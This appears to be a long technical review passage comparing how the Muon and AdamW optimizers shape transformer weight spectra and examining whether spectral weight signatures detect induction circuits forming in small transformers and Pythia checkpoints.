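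Liu, Wang and Luo (2026) argue in *MUSEC* that Muon amplifies weak directions too much, and that this contributes to unstable training and excessive growth of the weights. Their alternative lowers singular values above a threshold to the threshold and leaves the rest unchanged. With a threshold of 1, for example, the values 10, 1 and 0.1 become 1, 1 and 0.1. In their experiments on small language models, a smooth version of this method stayed stable over a wider range of learning rates than Muon and performed about equally well when both were well tuned.

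The failure of Newton–Schulz near zero may help by smoothing the updates. Under exact orthogonalization, a direction's update jumps from full size one way to full size the other way as its gradient passes through zero. With a finite number of iterations, the update passes through zero smoothly. Liu and colleagues cite a proof by Jiang and colleagues that exact orthogonalization can fail to converge when the loss has sharp corners, as it can in ReLU networks. They also cite a later proof by Li and Tsuchiya that the smoothing restores convergence.

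## What Muon and AdamW do to weight spectra

Training the same network on the same data with two optimizers shows how the choice of optimizer affects the spectrum. If one optimizer leaves the weights with a much higher effective rank and the network performs at least as well, good performance does not require the lower rank. Several groups have compared Muon, which moves the weights about equally far along every singular direction of its update, with Adam or AdamW.

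### Which matrices benefit from Muon

To study how optimizers affect factual recall, Wang and colleagues trained language models with 160 million parameters on web text for 10,000 steps, using Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest. The last column below gives each improvement over Adam as a share of the improvement from using Muon throughout the attention and MLP blocks.

| Matrices that use Muon | Validation loss | Share of full improvement |
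|---|---|---|
| None | 3.924 | 0% |
| Query and key | 3.893 | 9% |
| Value and output | 3.764 | 45% |
| MLP input | 3.717 | 58% |
| MLP output | 3.702 | 62% |
| Value, output and both MLP matrices | 3.586 | 94% |
| All attention and MLP matrices | 3.565 | 100% |

Switching the query and key matrices to Muon helped only a fifth as much as switching the value and output matrices, although both pairs have the same number of parameters. The improvements also overlap. Those from the value and output matrices, the MLP input and the MLP output add up to 164%, so the benefit of switching one matrix depends on which others already use Muon.

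Wang and colleagues then tracked the spectra during training with four measures of evenness, including their effective rank based on squared singular values and the share of energy in the top ten directions. Muon gave the value, output and MLP output matrices flatter spectra than Adam did on all four measures, from the start of training. The measures fluctuated during training and varied widely across ten random starts under Adam, but hardly varied under Muon. Weight decay can't explain the difference, because these runs didn't use it. They also found flatter spectra under Muon in a model with 700 million parameters.

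Muon also flattened the spectra of the query and key matrices, but using it on them barely lowered the loss, so a flatter spectrum is not enough on its own.

### Rare and common facts

Wang and colleagues attribute Muon's advantage to the way matrices store facts. A matrix can store a fact by mapping a vector that represents a question to one that represents its answer. If the vectors for different facts are perpendicular, each fact has its own singular direction in the gradient, with a singular value roughly proportional to how often the fact appears. If one fact is 99 times as common as another, gradient descent initially strengthens it about 99 times as fast, while Muon strengthens both equally. Adam can learn the facts evenly if each uses its own entries of the matrix, but very unevenly if they share entries.

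They prove a version of this for a one-layer model trained from zero weights without momentum. The proof requires perpendicular vectors, so the matrix must have at least as many dimensions as there are facts.

Their experiment goes well beyond that limit. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on questions about 32,768 invented people. The most common person appeared in 196,608 question-and-answer pairs, and each of the 16,384 rarest appeared in six. Muon, Adam and SGD all reached nearly perfect accuracy on the common people. On the rare people, Muon did much better than Adam, which did better than SGD. Using Muon only for the value, output and MLP matrices preserved most of Muon's advantage, but using it only for the query and key matrices did not.

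The questions test whether the model remembers facts from its training data. The experiment therefore links flatter spectra to better memorization of rare facts, but doesn't show that flatter spectra help a network generalize to new cases.

### Why flat updates need not give flat weights

An update changes the singular values of a matrix mainly through the part that lines up with the matrix's singular directions. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1. Adding 0.1 to the upper-left entry raises the larger singular value to 3.1. Adding 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries raises it only to 3.005, because this update mostly rotates the singular directions.

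In *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, Goyal and Ramkumar (2026) measured how much of each update lines up with the singular directions of the weights in a 12-layer language model. For a random update to a 768-by-768 matrix, this aligned part holds on average 1/768 of the energy, or 0.13%. It exceeded that level under every optimizer tested. AdamW concentrated the aligned part in the leading singular directions, so its steps tended to enlarge the singular values that were already large. Muon spread it almost evenly across the directions. This difference helps explain why AdamW lowered the effective rank of the weights much more than Muon did.

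Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026), in *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, derive an exact condition for a simplified process. They consider a linear regression problem with many perfect solutions. At each moment, the weights W move against their own orthogonalized form, UVᵀ, and a projection keeps them among the perfect solutions. As long as the rank stays fixed and the singular values remain distinct,

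dσᵢ/dt = −η αᵢ

In this problem the inputs multiply W from the left, so the columns of U are W's input directions. The factor αᵢ is the squared length of the part of the i-th input direction that is perpendicular to every training input. It ranges from 0, where the training data fully determine what W does along that direction, to 1, where they don't constrain it at all. The spectrum flattens only if αᵢ is large enough for the directions with the largest singular values, compared with its value for those with small ones.

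Suppose the singular values are 3, 1 and 1, which gives an effective rank of 2.59. If all three directions are completely free, each value shrinks by the same amount. A decrease of 0.5 leaves 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the effective rank falls to 2.22. If only the strongest direction is free, the values become 2.5, 1 and 1, and the effective rank rises to 2.70. The same flat update can therefore make the singular values more or less even, depending on the data.

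Muon orthogonalizes the momentum rather than the weights, so the simplified process matches Muon only when the momentum and weights have the same orthogonalized form. Beneventano and colleagues state that this was nearly true in small matrix problems, but the figure meant to show it is an empty placeholder. An AI system wrote all but one section of the paper, and the human authors reviewed its drafts. The abstract also lists a theorem about entropy that is not among the four in the body. The equation above is easy to check by hand, but the experimental claims need independent replication.

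In ten of those matrix problems, Muon's solutions had a nuclear norm 1.29 to 2.02 times the smallest possible. Their entropy was on average 1.08 higher than that of the solutions with the smallest nuclear norm, so their effective rank was typically about three times as high. When many solutions fit the data equally well, Muon can converge to one of much higher rank than a nuclear-norm penalty would produce.

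### Higher rank without a consistent advantage

Beneventano and colleagues also trained a language model with 124 million parameters for 5,000 steps, once with each optimizer. The entropy of the weight matrices was 0.38 higher on average under Muon, which corresponds to an effective rank about 46% higher. They report that Muon also reached a lower validation loss in small language models.

Both optimizers used the same peak learning rate, 0.0006, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Muon's orthogonalized update to a 768-by-768 matrix changes a typical entry by about 0.036 times the learning rate, whereas AdamW can change it by about the full learning rate. Unless the implementation scaled up Muon's updates, the Muon weights would have stayed much closer to their random initial values, and this alone would keep their rank high.

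Some of the published figures suggest that an unstated factor enlarged Muon's updates. For the attention input matrix under Muon, the paper gives a nuclear norm of 655.7 and an effective rank of 58.0, which it defines as (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …). Dividing the nuclear norm by the effective rank shows that the largest singular value is at least 11.3. But 5,000 exactly orthogonalized steps at a learning rate of 0.0006 could add at most 3 to a singular value, raising it from a usual starting value of about 1.5 to about 4.5, so either the updates were enlarged or the figures are wrong.

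In a small vision transformer trained to classify photographs, however, both optimizers preserved the stable rank of the weights, and AdamW performed better. Muon's tendency to keep many directions active may therefore help less when AdamW keeps them active too. Because the data and the task both changed, this comparison doesn't identify what reversed the ranking.

Weight decay can also put an upper limit on singular values. Chen and colleagues compared the final query, key and value matrices of a language model with 500 million parameters and described their singular values as regularized under Muon but not under AdamW. They attributed this to weight decay, which under Muon limits singular values to 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. In an image classifier with λ = 2, singular values that started above the limit of 0.5 fell below it within about 400 steps.

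Limiting the largest singular value can raise the stable rank even if the other values don't change. If the singular values are 4, 1, 1 and 1, lowering the first to 2 raises the stable rank from 1.19 to 1.75. Strong weight decay can therefore raise the stable rank under Muon, although it usually lowers rank under AdamW.

### Orthogonalizing part of the spectrum

Goyal and Ramkumar orthogonalized only some directions of the momentum matrix to find out which ones make Muon effective. At each step, they split the matrix's singular values at a threshold, set those on one side to 1, and left the others unchanged. They trained the 12-layer model for 1,530 steps on 800 million tokens.

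| Update | Threshold | Energy in orthogonalized part | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon: all directions | – | 100% | 3.280 |
| All but the few strongest directions | 0.003 | About 13% | 3.309 |
| Directions below a lower threshold | 0.001 | Under 13% | 3.409 |
| Strongest 28% of directions | 0.0001 | 96% | 3.425 |
| Strongest 1% of directions | 0.003 | 32% | 3.875 |
| AdamW with warmup | – | – | 3.396 |

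Warmup means raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training. The percentages are averages. Even with the same threshold, the share of directions it selects varies widely between matrices.

Because all singular values of the momentum were far below one, directions that kept their original values received tiny updates compared with the orthogonalized ones, and the network hardly trained along them. The experiment therefore tests which directions the network needs to train along. Neglecting the few strongest directions raised the loss by only 0.03, even though they held most of the momentum's energy, while neglecting the weaker 72% raised it by about 0.15. The weak directions must contain a signal that helps training once the optimizer amplifies it.

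A poor choice of learning rate doesn't explain this result. Raising the rate for the version with the strongest 28% of directions increased its loss from 3.425 to 3.521. Muon itself was much less sensitive. Its loss rose only to 3.332 when Goyal and Ramkumar cut its learning rate by a factor of ten.

The runs also show that a higher effective rank does not always come with a lower loss. The versions that orthogonalized the weaker directions kept roughly the same effective rank as Muon, but the one with a threshold of 0.001 had a slightly higher loss than AdamW with warmup, whose weights had a much lower rank. Goyal and Ramkumar conclude that a flat weight spectrum is easy to maintain but isn't what lowers the loss.

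A six-layer image classifier seemed to give the opposite result. Orthogonalizing only the singular values above 1 gave an accuracy of 93.4%, nearly the same as Muon's 93.5%, while orthogonalizing only the weaker ones did about as badly as SGD or worse. The important singular values in this network were mostly greater than 1, so orthogonalization shrank the strong directions instead of amplifying the weak ones. In the successful versions for both networks, the strongest directions did not dominate the update.

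### Softening the update

An update can also reduce the differences between directions without removing them. *HTMuon* (Pang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) raises each singular value of the momentum to the power 0.125. A power of 1 would give SGD with momentum, and a power of 0 would give Muon. With 0.125, two singular values that differ by a factor of 100 in the momentum differ by a factor of only 1.8 in the update.

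Pang and colleagues argue that weak directions consist mostly of noise and that well-trained networks tend to have heavy-tailed weight spectra, which Muon suppresses. Their method produced heavier tails and lower perplexity in language models of three sizes:

| Parameters | AdamW | Muon | HTMuon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 31.85 | 28.80 | 27.88 |
| 135 million | 23.33 | 22.23 | 21.25 |
| 350 million | 16.96 | 16.81 | 16.79 |

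Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so HTMuon's loss was lower than Muon's by 0.032, 0.045 and 0.001. The benefit almost vanished in the largest of these models, although Pang and colleagues report that faster versions of HTMuon also beat Muon at 1 billion parameters. Muon's advantage over AdamW also shrank, from 0.10 to 0.009.

Pang and colleagues also compared two versions of Muon with the same learning rate. The usual approximation, which leaves the singular values of the update somewhat uneven, performed better than exact orthogonalization. They think the approximation helps by reducing the influence of noisy directions.

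This can be consistent with the finding that weak directions carry a useful signal, because a direction can contain both signal and noise. Under HTMuon, a direction 100 times weaker than the strongest still receives an update more than half as large as the strongest direction's. Such a direction may benefit from a slightly smaller step, but almost no step would waste its signal. The power also changes the overall size of the update. HTMuon turns a singular value of 0.001 into 0.42, where Muon would give about 1, so part of the improvement could come from a different effective learning rate.

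Making an update's singular values exactly equal doesn't seem to matter much. Shumaylov and colleagues found in 2026 that updates with randomly chosen singular values could perform almost as well as Muon, according to Goyal and Ramkumar.

### Muon, grokking and rank thresholds

Among networks that Yunis trained with different amounts of weight decay, those with lower rank tended to generalize better. In the language model comparisons between Adam or AdamW and Muon, the optimizer that produced higher-rank weights usually reached the lower loss. So a rank threshold that identifies generalization under one optimizer may not do so under another. Suppose AdamW networks on some task generalize only after the effective rank of a matrix falls below 300. A Muon network could generalize while the same matrix stays at 500, and anyone using the AdamW threshold would wrongly conclude that it had not generalized.

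However, these language models provide only limited evidence about generalization. In Goyal and Ramkumar's runs, the validation loss stayed almost equal to the training loss, so the models were not memorizing their training text at the expense of new text. The comparisons show that a model can predict well at high rank, but they do not show how the rank of a Muon network differs before and after it begins to generalize.

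In grokking, a network fits its training data well before it generalizes. In 2025, Tveit and colleagues compared Muon and AdamW in small transformers on seven tasks, mostly modular arithmetic. Grokking began after about 103 epochs on average with Muon and 153 with AdamW. The study's speedup isn't evidence of what rank either group of networks had when it generalized. It also doesn't imply that Muon reached a low-rank solution sooner, since Mehendale and Chopra made an MLP grok seven times sooner by factorizing a matrix without limiting its rank.

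A direct test of the threshold would compare the effective rank of the same matrices under both optimizers when grokking begins, and would include Muon networks that only memorize. The choice of matrix would matter, because an embedding trained with AdamW might still compress while hidden layers trained with Muon keep a high rank.

Training settings also affect the measured difference in rank between Muon and AdamW. In Goyal and Ramkumar's experiment, AdamW with warmup ended with a higher weight rank than AdamW without it, and a lower loss (3.396 instead of 3.468). Comparing Muon with AdamW without warmup would therefore have exaggerated both the difference in rank and Muon's advantage in loss. Removing weight decay from AdamW barely changed its loss, but weight decay could still matter in a longer run.

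The learning rates in that experiment, 0.05 for Muon and 0.0018 for AdamW, imply updates of similar size. For a 768-by-768 matrix, Muon changes a typical entry by about 0.0018 per step, roughly the most that AdamW usually changes it. A large difference in step size therefore probably doesn't explain why the spectra differed.

Some of the difference in effective rank between AdamW and Muon could disappear in a longer run. The attention output matrices started at zero, and under AdamW their effective rank was still rising when training stopped after 1,530 steps. Comparing checkpoints with the same loss, as well as checkpoints from the same step, would help show how much of the difference comes from one optimizer learning faster than the other.

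## Induction circuits in small transformers

A rank threshold cannot distinguish between matrices that do very different things but have the same effective rank. The induction circuit allows a more specific test, because the later head can use the earlier head's output only if certain directions in their weights match. One can check this from the weights alone.

### Writing and reading the same directions

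In the "Marta Okafor" example, the previous-token head writes into the residual stream at "Okafor" that "Marta" came before it. It writes this along the output directions of its OV matrix. The induction head detects this information only if its QK matrix M responds strongly to the same directions. The score for attending from position i to position j is score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ M xⱼ, so the relevant directions of M are its input directions, which act on xⱼ.

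Researchers at the AI company Anthropic proposed a composition score for this match, which the forum post *formalizing composition* analyzes through singular vectors. If O is the earlier head's OV matrix, the score is

C = ‖MO‖ / (‖M‖ ‖O‖)

where the double bars denote the Frobenius norm. Writing out both singular value decompositions gives

C² = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢ · uⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all pairs of an input direction vᵢ of M and an output direction uⱼ of O, and aᵢ and bⱼ are the shares of each matrix's energy in those directions. C² is therefore an average squared overlap, in which strong directions count most.

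Suppose the residual stream has four dimensions, and the earlier head writes into direction 1 with gain 3 and direction 2 with gain 1. Here are three possible later heads:

| Later head reads | Singular values of M | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| Direction 1 with gain 2, direction 3 with gain 1 | 2, 1 | 0.85 |
| Direction 1 with gain 1, direction 3 with gain 2 | 2, 1 | 0.42 |
| Direction 3 with gain 2, direction 4 with gain 1 | 2, 1 | 0 |

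The three QK matrices have the same spectrum, so singular values alone can't show whether two heads are connected.

If the directions are random, each squared overlap averages 1/d in d dimensions, so the score is about 1/√d whatever the singular values are. This random baseline is 0.5 in the example, so the second head's 0.42 is unremarkable. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the baseline is 0.036. Even a perfect match can score low in that model, because each head works in 64 dimensions, and two heads that used the same 64 directions with equal gains would score only 1/√64 = 0.125. It is therefore best to compare a score with both the random baseline and the scores of other heads, as Li did when ranking the candidates for GPT-2's previous-token head.

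### Eigenvalue tests for copying and matching

A high composition score doesn't show that the later head uses the information correctly. A head that responded to "Marta" by attending to positions after "Peter" could have the same score as a working induction head.

To test whether a head copies, one can multiply its OV matrix by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other. The resulting table gives how much attending to each token raises the score of every token. An eigenvector of this table is a combination of tokens that the table only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scale factor. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to the combination raises the score of that same combination. A common summary is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values, which is 1 if all are positive and close to 0 for a large random matrix.

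With two tokens, a table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) copies each token and has eigenvalues 1 and 1. A table with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) swaps the tokens and has eigenvalues 1 and −1. A table with rows (−1, 0) and (0, −1) suppresses each token and has eigenvalues −1 and −1. All three tables have singular values 1 and 1, so only the eigenvalues distinguish copying from suppression.

However, the test isn't conclusive. A table with rows (4, 3) and (−2, −1) has positive eigenvalues, 2 and 1, but attending to the second token lowers that token's own score by 1.

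The same test works for matching, with the product MO placed between two copies of the embedding. Each entry of the resulting matrix shows how strongly a current token attends to a position that follows a given token, and in an induction head each token should match itself. Both tests are necessary because a head that matches well may not copy well. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, Li found no significant correlation between copying and three spectral measures of the QK matrix.

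### A shared subspace that forms with the behaviour

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, tracked two measures of this kind while training a transformer with two layers, one attention head per layer and no MLPs. The model learned to continue a repeated segment of 10 to 19 tokens placed among random tokens. They tested it on segments of 25 tokens, with different token frequencies than in training, so that it could succeed only by copying.

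The first measure, the diagonal score, compares the average diagonal entry of MO with the average of all its entries, in units of their standard deviation. It is closely related to the eigenvalue test, since a matrix's diagonal entries have the same sum as its eigenvalues. The second measure is the cosine of the smallest principal angle between the top ten output directions of O and the top ten input directions of M. Its random baseline is high, since two random ten-dimensional subspaces of this model's 64 dimensions would score about 0.67. Song and colleagues found similar results when they averaged over all ten angles, which lowers the baseline to about 0.40.

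At first the model learned only which tokens were common. Around step 2,000, its test error dropped sharply just as both weight measures jumped. The jumps in the weight measures therefore showed when the circuit formed but did not predict it. Li found the same timing for a different signature in public Pythia checkpoints.

Song and colleagues also trained models with the repeated segments drawn from a fixed pool. With fewer than about 740 segments, the model failed to learn the general rule within 20,000 steps. With 100, it memorized them, and the weight measures behaved very differently from those of the models that generalized. This is better evidence for a data-free signal than most results on effective rank, because the measures separated generalization from memorization in the same architecture. The model used rotary position embeddings, so M alone doesn't determine its attention scores,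 but including the rotation for distances of 5 to 20 tokens changed the measures little.

A transformer with one head per layer has only one pair of heads to check, but larger networks divide the computation among several heads. In Singh and colleagues' two-layer transformers, which had eight heads in the second layer, removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about 1%, because the other heads together could replace it. Three previous-token heads supplied information to several induction heads, so the score of any single pair could understate the strength of the whole circuit.

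One remedy is to look for directions that many heads share. In pretrained language models, Song and colleagues concatenated the QK matrices of the main induction heads and took the top singular directions of the result, 50 out of 768 in GPT-2. Removing these directions from a quarter of all attention heads sharply reduced accuracy on repeated text, while keeping only these directions in the same heads reduced it mildly. This shows that a small subspace found from the weights carries most of the information needed for copying. But the procedure wasn't entirely data-free, because the researchers first identified the induction heads by running repeated random tokens through the models.

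### Memories that form before the behaviour

Some parts of the circuit can appear in the weights before accuracy improves. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) generated sequences of characters using pair frequencies from Shakespeare. But in each sequence, a few trigger characters were always followed by one randomly chosen character, which the model could learn only from earlier in the same sequence.

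They fixed the embeddings and several other matrices of a two-layer transformer at random values. This left three attention matrices to train, each of which had to store a known set of pairs:

- The first layer's key matrix had to link each position to the one before it.
- The second layer's key matrix had to link each trigger to the trace that the previous-token head leaves of it.
- The second layer's output matrix had to link each attended character to a higher score for that character.

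The memory-recall measure is the share of input vectors uᵢ that a weight matrix W links to the correct output vector, meaning that vⱼᵀWuᵢ is larger for the correct vⱼ than for any other. With 65 characters, guessing would give about 1.5%. Computing the measure requires no input sequences, but it requires knowing which pairs the matrix should store. The singular values can't replace it, because a matrix that linked every character to a wrong partner could have the same singular values.

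To find the order of learning, Bietti and colleagues froze some of the matrices for the first 300 steps. With both key matrices frozen, attention was spread almost evenly over the sequence, but the output matrix still learned its pairs because the correct character always appears earlier in the sequence, while any other character may not. Accuracy stayed poor because the model couldn't identify which earlier character to copy. When they froze the output matrix instead, the key matrices learned nothing. Once the output matrix had learned its pairs, the key matrices could learn theirs, and accuracy became nearly perfect. Learning the second layer's key matrix before the first layer's was also easier than the reverse.

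The output matrix's recall is an early but unreliable sign of the circuit, because it also rose when frozen key matrices prevented the circuit from forming. A small decline in recall late in training also doesn't necessarily mean that the network is losing the circuit. When Bietti and colleagues trained all the layers together, the output matrix's recall eventually declined slightly. They suggest that another layer, which had been storing the ordinary pair frequencies, had begun to use the induction head's output.

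### Why the circuit forms abruptly

Singh and colleagues attribute the abruptness to how the parts of the circuit depend on one another. They trained transformers to label an image of a handwritten character by matching it to one of two labelled images shown before it. By supplying parts of the computation ready-made throughout training, they identified three parts that the network has to learn: the previous-token head, the induction head's matching, and its copying.

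The full transition from guessing to near-perfect accuracy took about 200,000 training iterations. It took about 75,000 when the previous-token head was supplied and about 50,000 when the copying was supplied. When two parts were supplied, the loss fell smoothly with little or no plateau.

A simple model illustrates this, with an output that is the product of three learned quantities. In its smallest version, the quantities are single numbers a, b and c, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². As in a three-layer linear network, each quantity barely changes while the other two are small. The table shows what happens when the quantities that training must learn start at 0.1 and the others stay at their final value of 1.

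| Parts to learn | Time until loss has fallen by 10% | Time until product reaches half its target |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Two | 0.93 | 2.3 |
| Three | 7.4 | 9.1 |

With three parts, the loss takes about 80% of the time to the halfway point to fall by a tenth. Each part nearly quadruples during that time, from 0.1 to 0.37, so the weights change substantially while performance barely improves. Isolating one of the parts would therefore give early evidence that the circuit is forming. In a real network, though, the growing part may be hidden in the random bulk. Its growth also doesn't show that the other two parts are growing, so the spectrum of a single matrix can change without a working circuit.

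The slowest part to learn also depends on the data. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of image classes, matching took longer to learn but copying did not. When they increased the number of labels, copying took longer but matching did not. Both changes delayed the full circuit. A detector that tracked only the QK matrix might therefore give a useful estimate of when the circuit forms on a task with many classes but a misleading one on a task with many labels.

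### Training around a spectral penalty

The weights can implement each part of an induction circuit in different ways, even if every circuit needs the same three parts. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li tested this by penalizing particular spectral patterns while training two-layer transformers with four heads per layer and no MLPs. In each sequence, a new random rule determined which token followed which, so the models had to infer the rule from the sequence. Noise replaced 10% of the tokens.

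Li trained some models with learned position vectors, which the model adds to the token embeddings, and others with rotary embeddings. Li used two penalties. The first pushed the antisymmetric part of every QK matrix towards zero. The second applied only to rotary models, whose attention scores contain a cosine term and a sine term. The cosine term is the same for a given distance forwards or backwards, while the sine term changes sign. The second penalty removed the sine term. Li trained five models from different random starts in each condition.

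| Positions | Penalty | Average step of formation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | None | 600 | – |
| Learned | Antisymmetric part of QK | 1,740 | 2.9 times |
| Rotary | None | 940 | – |
| Rotary | Antisymmetric part of QK | About 1,560 | 1.66 times |
| Rotary | Sine term | About 1,300 | 1.4 times |

Every penalized model formed strong previous-token and induction heads and ended with the same performance as the unpenalized models. All the delays were statistically significant, but none of the patterns was necessary for forming these heads or reaching that performance.

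The penalized models learned other ways to attend to the previous token. With learned positions, a head can favour neighbouring positions on both sides, because the model blocks attention to later tokens. A symmetric QK matrix is enough for this, though training took nearly three times as long to produce one. In the rotary models, the sine term can distinguish earlier from later tokens even when M is symmetric. With the antisymmetric part penalized, the previous-token head's preference for each distance was indistinguishable from that of an unpenalized model. Without the sine term, the head's preferences changed shape but still peaked at the previous token.

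This rerouting is a problem for any detector that relies on one spectral pattern. Penalizing the antisymmetric part reduced its relative size to about 0.005, compared with a random baseline of 0.71. A detector based on finding a strongly antisymmetric previous-token head would therefore have missed the circuit in all ten models trained with this penalty. Failing to find the pattern is only weak evidence against the mechanism, though finding it may still be good evidence that the mechanism is present.

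Ordinary training doesn't include these penalties, so a detector calibrated on one architecture might still work on similar models that find the same default solution. But the default may be easy to change. In a companion experiment that Li mentions, steering models with learned positions towards the symmetric solution, without banning the alternative, delayed formation by a factor of only 1.3.

A detector based on composition might be more robust. Both penalties constrain each QK matrix by itself, so the matrix can still overlap with an earlier head's OV matrix, and the circuit still requires that overlap. Li reports no composition scores for the penalized models, so this remains to be tested. The overlap can also occur on the other side of the QK matrix. In a model with learned position vectors, an earlier head can find the first "Marta" and copy its position to the second. The induction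 head then uses that position to attend to the token after the first "Marta". In this case the overlap is with the output directions of M, so a detector that checked only the input directions would miss it.

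## Do weight signatures appear before the behaviour in public language models?

In ordinary language models, which train without spectral penalties, a head's default pattern could still signal an induction circuit before it forms. Li looked for such a signal in 22 public checkpoints each of Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, from initialization to the end of training. Before downloading any of them, Li recorded three questions. Does the spectral signature of a previous-token head appear before, with or after its behaviour? Do the other heads change before or after the circuit forms? Can one predict from the weights which head will become the previous-token head?

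### Eigenvalues of the QK matrix

Li's signature uses the eigenvalues of the QK matrix M, which, unlike its singular values, depend on where M's outputs point. Where M rotates directions instead of only rescaling them, its eigenvalues are complex numbers, and their imaginary parts measure the rotation. Li's imaginary share is

Σ |Im λᵣ| / Σ |λᵣ|

where the λᵣ are the eigenvalues of M.

The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) both have singular values 1 and 1, but their eigenvalues differ. The first has eigenvalues 1 and 1 and an imaginary share of 0. The second, which rotates vectors by a quarter turn, has eigenvalues i and −i and an imaginary share of 1. When the first is used as a QK matrix, tokens attend to similar tokens. With the second, the score from token a to token b is always the negative of the score from b to a.

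Singular values can also change while eigenvalues stay the same. The matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) has eigenvalues 1 and 1, like the identity matrix, but its singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1. Li's results therefore don't rule out an earlier change in the singular values.

An untrained head has an imaginary share of about 0.61. Pythia uses rotary position embeddings, so Li also measured the share of a head's rotary weights that belongs to the sine term, the part of the attention score that distinguishes forwards from backwards. Random weights have a sine share of 0.5.

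### Three periods in the Pythia checkpoints

Li compared these measures with each head's behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The two models had nearly the same history.

| Training tokens | Attention to the previous token | Sine share of the future previous-token head | Median imaginary share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.5 billion | About 0.01 | 0.50, the random baseline | 0.61, the random baseline |
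| 1–4 billion | 0.37 at step 512, 0.95 at step 1,000 | Rises from the 3rd–4th percentile of heads to the 90th–99th | Not yet below the baseline |
| 4–300 billion | Already formed | Rises slowly to 0.58 | Falls to 0.40 and 0.45 |

Li concludes that the signature and the behaviour appeared together. Both jumped between steps 512 and 1,000, and Pythia has no public checkpoints in between. But if either came first, it was the behaviour, because at step 512, partway through the change, the head already gave 37% of its attention to the previous token, while its sine share was still lower than that of about 96% of heads.

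The answer to the third question was no, because the spectrum of the future previous-token head did not reliably distinguish it from the other heads before the circuit formed. At step 512, the future head's sine share ranked near the bottom in both models, but two models trained on the same data in the same order are limited evidence that a low share identifies the future head. Anyone who ran the models at that step would also already see the behaviour.

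Even after formation, the signature only narrows the search. The top tenth of Pythia-410m's 384 heads still contains 38 heads.

### Why the signature depends on how a model encodes position

Li compared seven trained models, which between them use three methods of encoding position. In each model, Li took the five heads that attended most strongly to the previous token and ranked their imaginary shares among those of all the model's heads.

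| Model | How position enters | Median percentile of the five heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned position vectors | 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned position vectors | 23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned position vectors | 14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | Bias added to the attention scores | 26 |
| Pythia-410m | Rotary, a quarter of each head's dimensions | 89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Rotary, a quarter of each head's dimensions | 85 |
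| Llama-3-8B | Rotary, all dimensions | 79 |

With learned position vectors, a head can find the previous token by matching the vectors of neighbouring positions, much as it would match similar content. BLOOM adds a distance-dependent bias directly to the attention scores, so its QK matrices don't need to encode position. In a rotary model, the head has to use rotations, which produce complex eigenvalues.

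All three rotary models rank above all four others. If the models were independent, this would happen by chance one time in 35. But two of the rotary models belong to the Pythia family, and counting Pythia once raises the chance to one in 15. The explanation is convincing mainly because the mechanism predicts the difference, and three models with the same head size also follow the pattern.

A detector tuned on Pythia would select heads with a high imaginary share, so it would miss GPT-2 small's known previous-token head, whose imaginary share is at the 22nd percentile.

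More frequent checkpoints would not make the imaginary share a useful early sign, because a trained previous-token head can have the same share as an untrained one. In Pythia-410m, strong previous-token heads end training at or above the random baseline, while the typical head ends 11 standard deviations below it. The previous-token heads stand out only because the shares of other heads fall, which happens after the circuit has formed.

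Yet the sine term matters in the finished models. When Li removed it from one previous-token head in Pythia-410m, the loss on repeated text rose from 0.52 to 2.24. A feature can therefore be important to a trained network without being visible early in training. However, networks trained without the sine term still learned induction.

### Activation spectra and their lead time

Studies of activations report an earlier signal. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed individual heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu ran 2,000 random sequences through each of up to ten checkpoints per model. Every sequence contains a pair of tokens A B and ends with A again, so an induction head should attend to B.

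A head's outputs at the second A form a matrix with 2,000 rows, and Xu computes the matrix's effective rank from its squared singular values. The result is close to 1 if the head outputs nearly the same vector for every sequence, and higher if its output depends on the sequence. This measure requires input data, and Xu built the inputs around the pattern that induction heads detect.

Xu counts a head as an induction head once it attends to B at least 50 times as much as uniform attention would. In all ten of the final induction heads that Xu examined, effective rank rose one or two checkpoints earlier. The strongest one in Pythia 1B is the main example:

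| Tokens | Effective rank of outputs | Attention to B, relative to uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 billion | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 billion | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.29 billion | 48.1 | 171.8 |

Xu describes this as a roughly 12-fold lead in tokens, from 0.54 to 6.29 billion. But Pythia has public checkpoints between the last two rows of the table. Xu used one of them, at 2.1 billion tokens, for a separate calibration, and at least one head there already attended to B 125 times as much as uniform attention would. If the head in the table had also formed by then, the lead was less than fourfold.

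In a small model with more closely spaced checkpoints, the weight signature did not clearly appear before the behaviour. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a 51-million-parameter model to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. In the four heads that did most of the retrieval in one run, effective rank rose from about 2 at step 400 to about 22 by step 800, while accuracy rose from 5% to at least 50%.

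Another difficulty is that effective rank gives false positives. In Pythia models, the first layer's heads start with an effective rank of about 60 because untrained attention spreads over all positions, so they would count as elevated before any event. Effective rank also rises two to four checkpoints before heads become attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token whatever the text. When Xu ranked Pythia-410m's heads by effective rank accumulated over training, the top 30 included only 3 of the 11 induction heads. Xu acknowledges that the measure indicates specialization in general, and that finding induction heads requires a separate test of what each head attends to.

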